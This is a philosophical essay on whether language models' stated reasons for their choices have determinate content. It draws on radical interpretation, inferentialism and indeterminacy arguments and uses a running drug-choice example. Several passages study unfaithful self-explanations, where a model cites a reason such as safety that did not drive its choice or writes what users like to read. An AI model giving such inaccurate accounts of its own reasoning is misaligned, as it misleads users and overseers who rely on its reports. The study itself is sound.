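# Whether AI systems' self-reported reasons have determinate content

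## What a self-reported reason is and what could be indeterminate about it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots built on these models answer questions, recommend actions and, when asked, give reasons for their recommendations. A self-reported reason is a system's statement that it chose, said or believed something because of a named consideration. When people give such reasons, listeners mostly accept them because they assume that the speaker has beliefs and desires and some awareness of them. No one has justified that assumption for language models. Philosophers disagree about whether these systems have beliefs at all, and even those who think they might have beliefs disagree about what would make an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another.

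Suppose a model receives descriptions of two drugs, picks drug A over drug B, and adds "because it is safer". In a similar experiment, Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models pairs of drug profiles that rated each drug low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug in a pair was better on every attribute, so each choice involved a trade-off. They asked the models to pick the drug that would most improve a patient's outcome over five years and to name the single most important attribute, in a fixed format such as "A. Safety."

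That reply raises three questions. What does the sentence mean? Does the model have an attitude, such as a belief or a preference, with that content? And did that attitude cause the model to choose A?

A "yes" to the question about meaning does not carry over to the question about attitudes. A leaflet that reads "safer than drug B" means something in English, and the leaflet believes nothing. Several philosophers take a comparable view of language models, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report in their survey of the field. Lederman and Mahowald hold that a model's sentences inherit their meaning from the human text behind them; Borg grants the sentences ordinary semantic content while denying the models any "original" aboutness of their own. (Even the first "yes" has its opponents. Bender and Koller argue that training on text alone never connects words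 to things, so that the output has no meaning beyond what readers bring to it.)

Even if a model has the attitude it reports, it may not have chosen for that reason. It might have a state that represents A as safer but choose A out of a habit of favouring whichever drug comes first in the prompt. Freedman and Toni showed each profile equally often as A and as B, which helps keep such a habit from being mistaken for a view about drugs. People can also have a reason without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes someone who has two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but who acts on only one of them. A later section covers what makes that reason the one the person acted on; Donald Davidson's influential answer was that it caused the action.

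But if the model has no attitude towards A's safety, then no such attitude can have produced the choice. More generally, *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) argues that, on any view of what reasons are, a subject can act for a reason only if it stands in some cognitive relation to that reason, probably one at least as strong as belief.

### Justifying, motivating and explanatory reasons

The word "reason" has different uses, and much confusion about self-reports comes from mixing them up. A justifying reason, which philosophers usually call a normative reason, is a consideration that favours an action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity is a reason for a Chancellor to introduce one, whether or not she considers it. A motivating reason is the consideration someone actually acts on. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because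 it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

An explanatory reason explains why an agent acted. It need not favour the action or have figured in the agent's thinking. For example, the fact that Othello believes Desdemona unfaithful explains why he kills her. But when he deliberates, he thinks about what she has supposedly done and hardly at all about his own beliefs, so his motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. Desdemona was in fact faithful, which shows that an agent can act on a consideration that is false. Some philosophers prefer to call such a consideration an "apparent" reason.

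"Because it is safer" purports to give the model's motivating reason for choosing A. Anyone with the two profiles can easily confirm that A has the better safety rating and that safety matters to patients, but this only establishes a justifying reason. The self-report would still be false if the order of the options drove the choice, because the order would then be the explanatory reason and the model would have had no motivating reason of the kind it cited.

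The system might have had no motivating reason at all. Many philosophers hold that to act for a reason, an agent must see something to be said for the act. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios, who sees nothing good in doing so and seems not to be acting for a reason. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues similarly that technical explanations of machine-learning models do not reveal the models' own reasons for their classifications. On one of the two families of views he considers, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. It therefore presupposes recognisable concerns and beliefs, which he thinks black-box models lack. A chatbot is a harder case than a classifier because it will reply when someone asks why safety matters, though whether its replies are accurate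 is the point in dispute.

### Content and determinacy

The content of a sentence or mental state is what it means or is about, and philosophers usually specify it by the conditions under which the sentence or state is true or satisfied. A propositional attitude is a state directed at such a content. Believing that A is safer, hoping that it is, and intending to make it so are different attitudes towards the same proposition. Content makes error possible. A rash carries information about the drug that caused it, but it can't be mistaken about the drug. Millière and Buckner treat the capacity to be incorrect as what separates a representation from a mere causal effect.

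Content is determinate when the facts settle it, so that rival assignments are wrong and not merely less convenient. Consider three candidates for the state behind the word "safer" in the drug example:

- A causes fewer serious harms to patients.
- A has the higher entry in the row labelled "Safety".
- A is the option that a cautious adviser would recommend.

In an ordinary prompt the three candidates go together, and nothing in the reply distinguishes them. But once the user mentions that the safety row rates only the tamper-proofing of the bottle, a model should withdraw its reason if its state concerned harm to patients and keep it if its state concerned the row. Facts about what a model would do can therefore eliminate candidates. The dispute is over whether all the facts together (actual and possible behaviour, internal structure, training history) eliminate all but one. If two remain,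 there is no further truth about which one the model's state concerned.

Indeterminacy can be a matter of degree. It might be indeterminate whether a state is about harm to patients or a cautious adviser's recommendation, but clear that it doesn't mean that A is cheaper. Its content would then be determinate enough for many purposes.

Vagueness is different. Suppose A causes more headaches and B causes one more stroke per hundred thousand patients. There may be no fact about which is safer, even between speakers who understand the word perfectly well. But vagueness leaves only borderline cases like this one open. In the tamper-proofing example, by contrast, the first two candidates can yield clear but opposite verdicts. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because some theorists explain vagueness itself as indecision among many slightly different meanings, but those meanings agree about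 the clear cases.

Indeterminacy is also different from ignorance of a settled fact. The Chancellor may die without telling anyone why she introduced the tax, but she still had her reason. We are often ignorant in this way about language models. David Chalmers has urged researchers to interpret AI systems by finding the propositions that describe their goals and models of the world, but he conceded, in a passage that *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) quotes, that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for doing so. Failing to find such propositions is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

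The two issues can be separated in models because developers can, in principle, record every weight and activation involved in a reply. Someone with that record could know every number that led to "A" and still ask whether those numbers amount to a belief that A is safer. More measurements of the same kind would not answer that question, which requires a theory of what determines content. The main candidates appeal to rational relations among an agent's states, inferential role, causes and training history, or conscious experience.

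### How a model comes to write the sentence

A language model is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turn an input into an output. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers show the network trillions of tokens of human writing and adjust the weights so that it assigns a high probability to the token that comes next. In much of that writing, people say why they did things. A model can therefore learn "I chose this one because it is safer" as a pattern of text before anyone has asked it to choose anything.

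Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is poor at conversation. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that it may follow a question with another question, because questions often come in runs in its training text. Developers then train it further on curated dialogues between a user and an assistant. This stage uses far less data than pretraining, about 0.6 billion tokens compared with 4 trillion in Šekrst's example. Next, human annotators compare two candidate answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer the annotators favour, often using a second network that predicts the annotators' preferences. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

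Šekrst stresses that no one checks a model's internal states at any point in this further training. So an annotator who prefers "because it is safer" to "because it came first" rewards the better-sounding reason, regardless of what drove the model's choice.

Some direct evidence shows where models' statements about themselves come from, though it concerns statements about consciousness rather than reasons. Šekrst followed two families of small models through 66 pretraining checkpoints and, for one of them, three later stages of training. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the curated dialogues. When the models received the same questions without chat formatting, most of the trained self-description disappeared. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, but *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*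 describes a similar finding for a much larger model. It quotes a document in which Anthropic, Claude's developer, traced Claude Mythos Preview's professions of uncertainty about its own experience to the training data and often found material written to shape the model's character.

A model trained to predict text may still do more than repeat phrases. For example, training to predict text about drugs may well produce internal states that track which drug is safer. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for mistaking the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

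The final step is a lottery. For each position in the reply the network gives every token a score, and the software draws one token at random according to the scores. If only "A" and "B" are in play, with scores a and b, then at the standard setting

P(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If A's score is one point higher than B's, the model picks A with a probability of about 0.73. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this way of turning scores into probabilities is exactly the conditional logit rule economists use to model human choice, and interprets the scores as an index of utility. In the economist's sense, then, the model prefers A, but it will still pick B in roughly 27 runs out of 100, and can then write a reason for B just as fluently. A consideration such as safety could explain why the model favours A, but only the random draw explains why A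 came up on a particular run. Explanations also vary from run to run, which is why *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests of self-explanations that treat a single run as definitive.

The position of the reason in the text also matters. In "A. Safety.", the letter comes first, so the choice is already in the text when the network computes the word "Safety", and the word cannot have contributed to it. The reason may still be right, because the same weights process the same drug profiles both times, and whatever raised the score of "A" may also raise the score of "Safety", though nothing guarantees that it does. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) concludes that "explanations" of this sort are not really explanations, which is too strong if it means they cannot be right.

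Unlike a reason written afterwards, a reason that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, because it becomes part of the input from which the answer is produced. It may not do so, since the model can already lean towards one answer before it starts reasoning and then write reasoning that leads there. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logical validity of a reasoning trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

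### What depends on the answer

The most immediate use of self-reported reasons is to explain decisions. If a doctor asks a model to choose between drugs A and B and it recommends one "because it is safer", she can use that reason to decide what to check and when to distrust the advice, provided that safety influenced the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the output. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model judges whether a colleague, Jordan, acted generously or to take credit. Adding the word "secretly" to the story flips the verdict, and an unfaithful explanation still discusses generosity without mentioning that word.

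How much this should worry users is debatable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their answers help an observer predict what the models will do on related inputs. An explanation can be useful in this way even if it is indeterminate exactly what belief lies behind it. Some researchers go further and argue that we should accept simple reasons from machines because we accept them from people, whose decisions are just as opaque. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects this comparison. Graff has the more practical worry that describing a model's output in the language of reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on it too much.

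The other use is as evidence about the system itself. We find out whether people are in pain largely by asking them. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed that, under the right circumstances, AI systems' statements about themselves could help show whether they have experiences or desires that matter morally. They considered the reports of models at that time spurious and suggested training models to give better ones. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares what models say they prefer with what they choose as they move through a virtual environment. According to Šekrst, Anthropic has committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording their preferences.

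Šekrst sets two conditions for such statements to count as evidence of the states they describe. The statement must be about the machine that produces it, and it must depend on the state it describes. The second condition concerns the link between the attitude and the report, not whether the attitude produced the choice. That link can fail even when the report is true. A model might choose A because it believes A is safer, but write "because it is safer" only because people usually write that. It would then have written the same thing even if the belief had played no part.

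Šekrst found no model that met both conditions, and holds that a trained denial of inner states is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation. Better tracing of reports to their sources could in principle fix that sort of failure, but not indeterminacy. If nothing settles whether a model's state is about harm to patients or about a row in a table, there is no more specific preference to find.

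## How rational relations to other states could fix content

Suppose some state lies behind a model's sentence "because it is safer". On one family of theories, that state is about safety because of its rational relations to the system's other states, such as the evidence that would support it and the choices it would justify. The idea has two main forms. Interpretationists start with the whole agent and look for the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of it, while inferential-role theorists start with a single state and look at the inferences that lead to and from it.

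### Lewis's problem

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, how his parts affect one another, his history, and what he would do in other circumstances. We know nothing yet about his mind. The problem is to work out from the physical facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean.

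Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone could discover the mental facts in practice. He used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise that question. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs. So if the physical facts don't settle which of two accounts of Karl's attitudes is correct, the attitudes themselves are indeterminate.

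The constraints come from common sense. We all know roughly how beliefs and desires relate to evidence, speech and action, and Lewis thought these platitudes implicitly define the words "belief" and "desire". On his view, having beliefs means having states that fit the platitudes well enough. He listed six principles.

The principle of charity says that we should interpret Karl as believing and wanting what, by our lights, he ought to. Lewis preferred a version that allows for honest mistakes. It ascribes to Karl roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, whereas a cruder version would ascribe our own opinions to him. If a model's training text included a fraudulent trial reporting that drug A is safe, Lewis's version gives us reason to ascribe that false belief to the model.

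The rationalization principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis stated it in terms of decision theory. Whatever Karl does should have the highest expected utility of the options open to him, where the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σ C(s) × U(a, s).

Here C(s) is Karl's credence, or degree of belief, that the circumstances are *s*, and U(a, s) is how much he values the result of doing *a* in those circumstances. The sum runs over all possible circumstances. "What he does" means raw movement. The data include the path Karl's fingers follow, but describing that movement as signing a cheque is part of the interpretation. Likewise, the data include a model's production of the token "A", and the claim that it recommended a drug is an interpretation.

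The other four principles concern language. Truthfulness ties meanings to attitudes. If a sentence of Karl's is true only when a lion is present, he should want not to say it when there is no lion, and should expect the same of the people he talks to. Generativity requires the meanings of his sentences to follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules. The manifestation principle requires that Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason for secrecy or deception. The triangle principle requires his beliefs to be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

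Manifestation seems to give self-reports some authority, since a model disposed to write "A is safer" would normally count as believing it. But Lewis thought this principle redundant. In his preferred method, the interpreter first works out Karl's attitudes, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour to rationalise, and then works out what his words mean. Other evidence can therefore outweigh a self-report. If a model always picks whichever drug is listed first and writes "because it is safer", the best interpretation may be that it writes what users like to read.

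In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis wrote that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He now held that Karl's attitudes are those assigned by the scheme that works best for Karl's kind. A hardware state in a mass-produced calculator, for example, counts as storing a particular number because of what that state does in calculators of that type. It still counts as storing that number in a defective unit where it does something else. For a language model, the obvious kind is the many runs of one set of weights. The best scheme for all of them could ascribe a belief that A is safer even on the occasional run where random sampling produces "B". Lewis conceded that it may be unclear which kind is relevant, and that several schemes might tie, in which case Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict.

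### Davidson and Dennett

Lewis was responding to the work of Donald Davidson. As Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, while Lewis's has all the physical facts. More precisely, Davidson's interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances, but doesn't yet know what the sentences mean.

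Interpreting a speaker involves a circle, because working out what she means depends on knowing what she believes, and vice versa. Someone who holds the sentence "A is safer" true may mean that A is safer and believe that, or mean that A is cheaper and believe that instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is mostly right about simple matters. If she keeps making a certain sound when a rabbit is present, we guess that the sound is about rabbits. We then test that guess against what else she says, and revise our view of her beliefs and meanings until neither needs further changes.

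Davidson's principle of charity has two parts. The first, coherence, is that the speaker's beliefs should mostly fit together. The second, correspondence, is that in the most basic cases her beliefs are about the things in the world that cause them. His theory therefore relies on causal relations as well as rational ones.

The difference between Lewis's data and Davidson's matters for language models because researchers can look inside them. Chalmers proposes a "computational" version of radical interpretation, in which the interpreter starts from the network's structure, weights, activations and history, plus relevant facts about its environment. These data are much closer to what Lewis imagined than anything we could get for a human being. But Lewis's six principles mostly relate Karl's attitudes to his evidence, speech and movements. They make little direct use of his internal workings,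 so they offer little help in interpreting a record of a model's activations.

Daniel Dennett judges an interpretation by how well it predicts behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that the thing will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent: we work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, over a wide range of cases, is a believer in the full sense, and its beliefs are those in the most predictive interpretation. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance,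 but whether its predictions come true is an objective matter.

Dennett did not attribute beliefs to everything that can be interpreted as a rational agent. He joked that his lectern could be an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but he excluded it because this interpretation predicts nothing we didn't already know. A thermostat is a better candidate, but it has nothing as specific as a belief about heat, because the same mechanism, wired up differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we give it other ways to learn about the temperature, and let it buy fuel and check the draught-proofing, it becomes harder to find anything else it could be controlling. Eventually only one interpretation remains in practice, though Dennett thought that strict uniqueness was never guaranteed.

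Likewise, in the drug example, a program that only compares entries in a row could rank hotels just as well, and nothing ties its states to patients. If a model can also read trial reports, warn about overdoses and ask whether the patient is pregnant, its states would be much harder to interpret as being about another subject.

Dennett also saw that language can make our attitudes look more precise than they are. For example, a customer asks for some baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. Freedman and Toni's request for the single most important attribute was much like the waiter's question. The answer "Safety" is clear, but the state behind it may have been a vaguer leaning towards the better-looking profile.

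Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply these theories to language agents, which are programs that give a language model a memory and have it make plans. One such agent, built on GPT-3.5 in 2023, lived in a simulated town and had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. They argue that this behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party, and conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on any viable interpretationist theory. This case is unusually easy, however, because the designers had written the goal into the agent's description. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also note that some interpretationists require background conditions in addition to interpretability.

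### From choices to beliefs

The interpreter collects data, lists the possible assignments of beliefs and desires, scores each for rationality and charity, and selects the best. Suppose a model chooses between drugs A and B in three prompts.

1. A has the better safety rating, and the prompt lists it first.
2. The ratings are the same, but the prompt lists B first.
3. A is first again, but the user explains that the safety row rates only the tamper-proofing of the bottle, and that A causes more serious side effects than B.

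The model picks A, then A, then B. The table compares these choices with those the model would make under each of three possible desires, if it correctly believed the information in each prompt.

| What the model wants | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious harm to patients | A | A | B |
| The higher entry in the safety row | A | A | A |
| Whichever drug comes first | A | B | A |
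| *What it chose* | *A* | *A* | *B* |

Only the desire for less harm fits all three choices, unless the model wants patients to suffer and believes each time that the drug it picks is the more harmful one. Those perverse attitudes have what philosophers call structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's attitudes. They lack substantive rationality, which requires believing what the evidence supports and wanting what is worth wanting. The model would have to read a good safety rating as a sign of danger and then choose the drug for that reason. Charity counts heavily against this interpretation, but the rationalization principle alone would allow it.

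No one has given an exact formula for the scoring. A defender of the second row could say the model wants the higher entry but misread prompt 3, and we would have to decide how much an unexplained mistake should count against that row. Testing more prompts would help, since a theory that needs a new mistake for every case it doesn't fit soon looks implausible.

Choices like these show which drug the model thinks safer but not how confident it is. To measure that, we can ask what it would pay for a bet, a method usually traced to Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s. Suppose a system will pay up to 6 units for a ticket that is worth 10 if drug A is safe and nothing otherwise. At a price of exactly 6, it does not care whether it buys the ticket. Buying would gain it 4 units if A is safe and lose it 6 if A is not. If *p* is its credence that A is safe, then

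4p − 6(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.6.

This calculation assumes that each additional unit is worth as much to the system as the one before, and that units are worth the same to it whether or not A is safe. We can't confirm either assumption from the price alone, and the next section covers what happens without them.

Tickets can also help to separate contents. A second ticket could be worth 10 if the table rates A "high" for safety. A system that can see such a rating should pay almost 10 for this ticket, even if it will pay only 6 for the first. A system that pays these different prices treats the drug's safety and the table's rating as different things. If it always paid the same for both, even after learning that the row was about bottles, we would have reason to doubt that it could tell them apart. This test assumes that the system understands the tickets, which on Lewis's approach is part of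 what we are trying to establish.

### What "safer" has to do

Interpretationists give a state whatever content makes the best sense of the whole agent. In conceptual role semantics, which Ned Block and Gilbert Harman developed, a state gets its content from its own connections to other states. In Block's example, the equation *f = ma* does not quite define force, mass or acceleration, but someone who learns how the three constrain one another has learned much of what the words mean. Block's conceptual roles also included connections to sensory input and behaviour. Millière and Buckner report that he wondered whether a role is a kind of content or only helps to determine it.

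But if the content of a state depended on whatever inferences a system happened to draw from it, a system that reasoned badly about safety would have a different concept rather than a mistaken view of safety. Robert Brandom avoids this result by appealing to the inferences that speakers are answerable for. When you assert something, you take on a commitment that others may ask you to justify. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives his examples. If you are committed to a figure being rectangular, you are also committed to it being polygonal, whether or not you have noticed. A red sky in the morning entitles a sailor to predict a storm, but a rising barometer can take that entitlement away. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

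We can now say what a state would have to do to mean that A is safer than B:

- A report that B causes more fatal bleeding should count in its favour.
- Together with the claim that B is safer than C, it should commit the system to the claim that A is safer than C.
- It should normally entitle the system to suggest A for a frail patient, though not if A doesn't work.
- It should exclude the claim that B is safer than A.
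- It should not exclude the claim that A is less effective, or that a cautious adviser would recommend B because A is useless.

This is enough to distinguish the three candidates from the previous section. The tamper-proofing example already separated harm to patients from the safety row. A state about what a cautious adviser would recommend differs from both, because the system would have to give it up if it learned that the adviser prefers B.

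Brandom, however, thinks claims get their meaning from a social practice in which speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements, so having the right dispositions is not enough. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models only produce candidate moves in this practice, and that humans decide what standing those moves have. On this view, a model's "because it is safer" can be meaningful even though the model has not committed itself to anything. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) warns that readers may use an overstated claim as a premise in their own reasoning, while whatever produced it never has to answer for it.

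The contrast may be too sharp. A model that withdraws its reason when the user mentions bottles, and points out when the user's own claims conflict, does some of the scorekeeping itself. But it is less clear who would still be bound by the commitment in a new conversation, where the model has no memory of this one.

### Can text teach these roles?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's conceptual roles produced the text. Just as we can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity causes them, a system that has to predict what people write may recover some of the relations among the concepts they were using. For example, the conceptual role of a postage stamp is roughly that you pay for it and it gets your letter delivered, even if it isn't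 paper or visible. Text contains a great deal about payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill also cite evidence, from models of that period, that the numerical representations of words captured a scale from "safe" to "dangerous".

They don't claim that models have everything humans have. They treat reference to things in the world as an optional part of a concept's role. They also insist that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture or training data.

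An obvious objection is that statistical association is not inference. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) gives a toy example in which each word is represented by how often it occurs near "paws", "bark" and "wing". The counts are 50, 77 and 3 for "dog", 48, 4 and 2 for "cat", and 0, 10 and 47 for "bird". One standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "bird" and "cat". That seems sensible, but the numbers don't capture the fact that a dog can't be a cat. Likewise, "safe" and "dangerous" are closely associated, although each excludes the other.

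Unlike models that only count neighbouring words, modern models adjust the representation of each word to its context, so "safe" can be represented differently after "not". This makes it possible for them to learn something like inference, but it doesn't show that they have. Millière and Buckner think it is unclear whether models have the inferential roles Block had in mind or only simulate them, without the normative force of real inference.

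The empirical part of this question is whether a model's representation of drug A as safer leads it to the right conclusions when we rephrase the question, add a "not" or ask about a third drug. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick has argued that we should settle such disputes by studying models' representations and not by thought experiment alone. But we can't learn from such studies whether the model *ought* to draw those conclusions. For that we need a source of norms, such as Brandom's social practice or a function that training has given the representation.

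Text may also leave out part of a claim's role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism requires some interaction with the world to ground meaning. Brandom counts perception and action as parts of a claim's role and rejects "hyper-inferentialism", the view that inferences between claims are enough to fix content. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that models which also process images could fit Brandom's position. A text-only model knows about strokes only from what people write about them, but if it can place orders with a pharmacy, its view of what is safer at least has consequences outside the conversation.

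### If one belief changes, does everything?

If every inference contributes to content, then any change of belief seems to change the content of every sentence. Suppose a model learns that drug A interacts with grapefruit juice. It will now draw slightly different conclusions from "A is safer", so the sentence's inferential role changes slightly. So do the roles of all the sentences connected to it, directly or indirectly, and eventually that includes every sentence. Peter Pagin calls this the "total change thesis". It would mean that a doctor and a model with different medical knowledge could never mean the same thing by "safer". It would also mean that a model that had learned anything between choosing A and giving its reason could no longer report the belief that led to the choice.

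One reply is that roles need only be similar. Grindrod and colleagues point out that the representations in a language model can change position with or without changing their distances from one another. Moving every town on a map a mile east, for example, would change their positions but not the distances between them. The researchers argue that only changes in relative distance matter for communication. They built two small language models and tracked how these distances changed as the amount of training text grew. Roughly, the more often and the more consistently a word was used, the less it moved relative to other words. A common word like "safe" should therefore be fairly stable.

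To compare two systems in this way, we first have to know which of their states to match up. Work from 2017, cited by Piantadosi and Hill, gives some reason to think we can. It aligned word representations from different languages well enough to translate between them, without starting from a dictionary. The more serious difficulty is that states with similar roles can still differ in important ways. In ordinary prompts, a state about harm to patients and a state about the safety row lead to nearly all the same conclusions, so we need to know which of the remaining differences matter.

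Another reply is that only a privileged core of inferences fixes content. The core would include the inference from "safer" to "fewer serious harms, other things being equal" but no inferences about grapefruit, so the model could learn about grapefruit without changing its concept of safety. But no one has found an agreed way to decide which inferences belong in the core. W. V. Quine doubted that there was any principled distinction between truths of meaning and beliefs we are merely very reluctant to give up.

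Perhaps we don't need one. Lewis faced the same problem about his own principles, and said it was enough that they were very firmly built into our common system of belief. The core of "safer" might similarly consist of the inferences that speakers would not give up without suspecting a change of subject. Someone who denies that a drug is safer if it kills fewer people, all else being equal, seems to mean something different by "safer". This core would rule out the safety row and the cautious adviser, but it would not settle how many headaches are as bad as a stroke.

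## Why rational fit can leave several interpretations standing

The inferences that belong to "safer" rule out some readings of a model's reason, such as the one about a row in a table. Several well-known arguments are meant to show that other readings always remain. In an interview with Imperfect Cognitions (2015), the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams described these arguments as attempts to show that "wild and crazy" interpretations can rationalise an agent's actions in the light of its evidence just as well as sensible ones.

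### Quine's rabbits

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, with no dictionary and no interpreter. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word on other occasions and finds that people assent to it when a rabbit is present and dissent when there isn't one. "Rabbit" seems the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" (such as an ear or leg still joined to the animal) and "rabbit stage" (a brief stage in the life of a rabbit) fit the record equally well, because both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

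Counting also fails to settle whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to rabbit parts. One rabbit has many parts, so the linguist could point first at an ear and then at a leg, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she has to ask in the local language, so she must already have translated some phrase as "is the same as". If that phrase means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answer "yes" is correct even if "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts. Whenever she changes her translation of one word, she can change her translation of another so that the whole still fits the speakers' answers.

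The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this Quine's "argument from below", which concerns what individual words refer to. His "argument from above" concerns whole sentences. Quine thought all possible observations would leave room for rival theories in physics, so a translator who has only the foreigners' responses to observations as evidence could credit them with any of those theories. He considered the claim about whole sentences more serious. In *Pursuit of Truth*, in a passage EncycloSearch reproduces, he wrote of "divergences that remain unreconciled even at the level of the whole sentence".

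In the drug example, the argument from below would leave open whether "A" refers to a drug or to the present stage of a drug. A doctor would not need to know which, because "A is safer" would be true in the same circumstances either way, and she would check the same trial results.

### Swapping two drugs

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument produces much stranger interpretations. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* summarises a version in which "cat" applies to cherries and changes elsewhere in the language compensate.

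Suppose drug A is safer than drug C, and C is safer than drug B. On the ordinary interpretation, "safer than" applies to the ordered pairs (A, C), (C, B) and (A, B). A second interpretation swaps A and B throughout. On this interpretation, the name "A" refers to drug B, "B" refers to drug A, and "C" still refers to drug C. With the same swap in the pairs, "safer than" applies to (B, C), (C, A) and (B, A).

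| Sentence | Ordinary pair | Swapped pair | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is safer than B" | (A, B) | (B, A) | True |
| "C is safer than B" | (C, B) | (C, A) | True |
| "C is safer than A" | (C, A) | (C, B) | False |

The two changes cancel out. Each simple sentence keeps its truth value, so every sentence built from them with "not", "and" or "or" does too. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, makes the same point by swapping a man called Billy with the Taj Mahal, and proves that the construction works for a framework rich enough to handle natural languages. If we also make the swap in merely possible situations, "A is safer than B" is true in exactly the same possible situations on both interpretations, which differ only in what the individual words contribute.

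Putnam thought the argument showed that a view he called metaphysical realism leads to an absurd conclusion, that "cat" might refer to cherries. On this view, even a theory that was ideal by every test we could apply might still be false. Van Fraassen writes that the argument is clearly right, but "What is not clear is just what it is right about."

A relative of the argument changes what whole sentences say. Pruss (2018), in *World shuffling and quantifiers*, shuffles possible worlds instead of objects. Suppose drug A is both safer and cheaper than B. There are four possibilities:

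1. A is safer and cheaper (the actual case).
2. A is safer but not cheaper.
3. A is cheaper but not safer.
4. A is neither.

Suppose we swap possibilities 2 and 3, so that each sentence has in one the truth value it used to have in the other. "A is safer" was true in 1 and 2, so it is now true in 1 and 3, which are exactly the possibilities in which A is cheaper. Similarly, "A is cheaper" now means that A is safer. The logical relations between sentences are all unchanged, and because possibility 1, the actual one, was not moved, every sentence also keeps its actual truth value. So we can't distinguish a state about safety from a state about price by logical relations or actual truth values, even using both together.

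Links to evidence and action rule out more interpretations. A report of fatal bleeding should change the system's opinion of A's safety but not its opinion of A's price. But Williams thinks that even these links don't settle what the system's thoughts are about, a problem he calls the bubble puzzle. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers explains that an agent's perceptions and actions always concern a limited region around it, so an interpreter can shuffle the contents of its thoughts about everything further away and still fit what it perceives and does. That region would seem to be very small for a chatbot that never meets a patient.

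### Bending a word

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives an arithmetical version of the problem. Imagine you have never added a number as large as 57. You are asked for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. All your earlier answers agree with both functions, so they can't show which one you meant.

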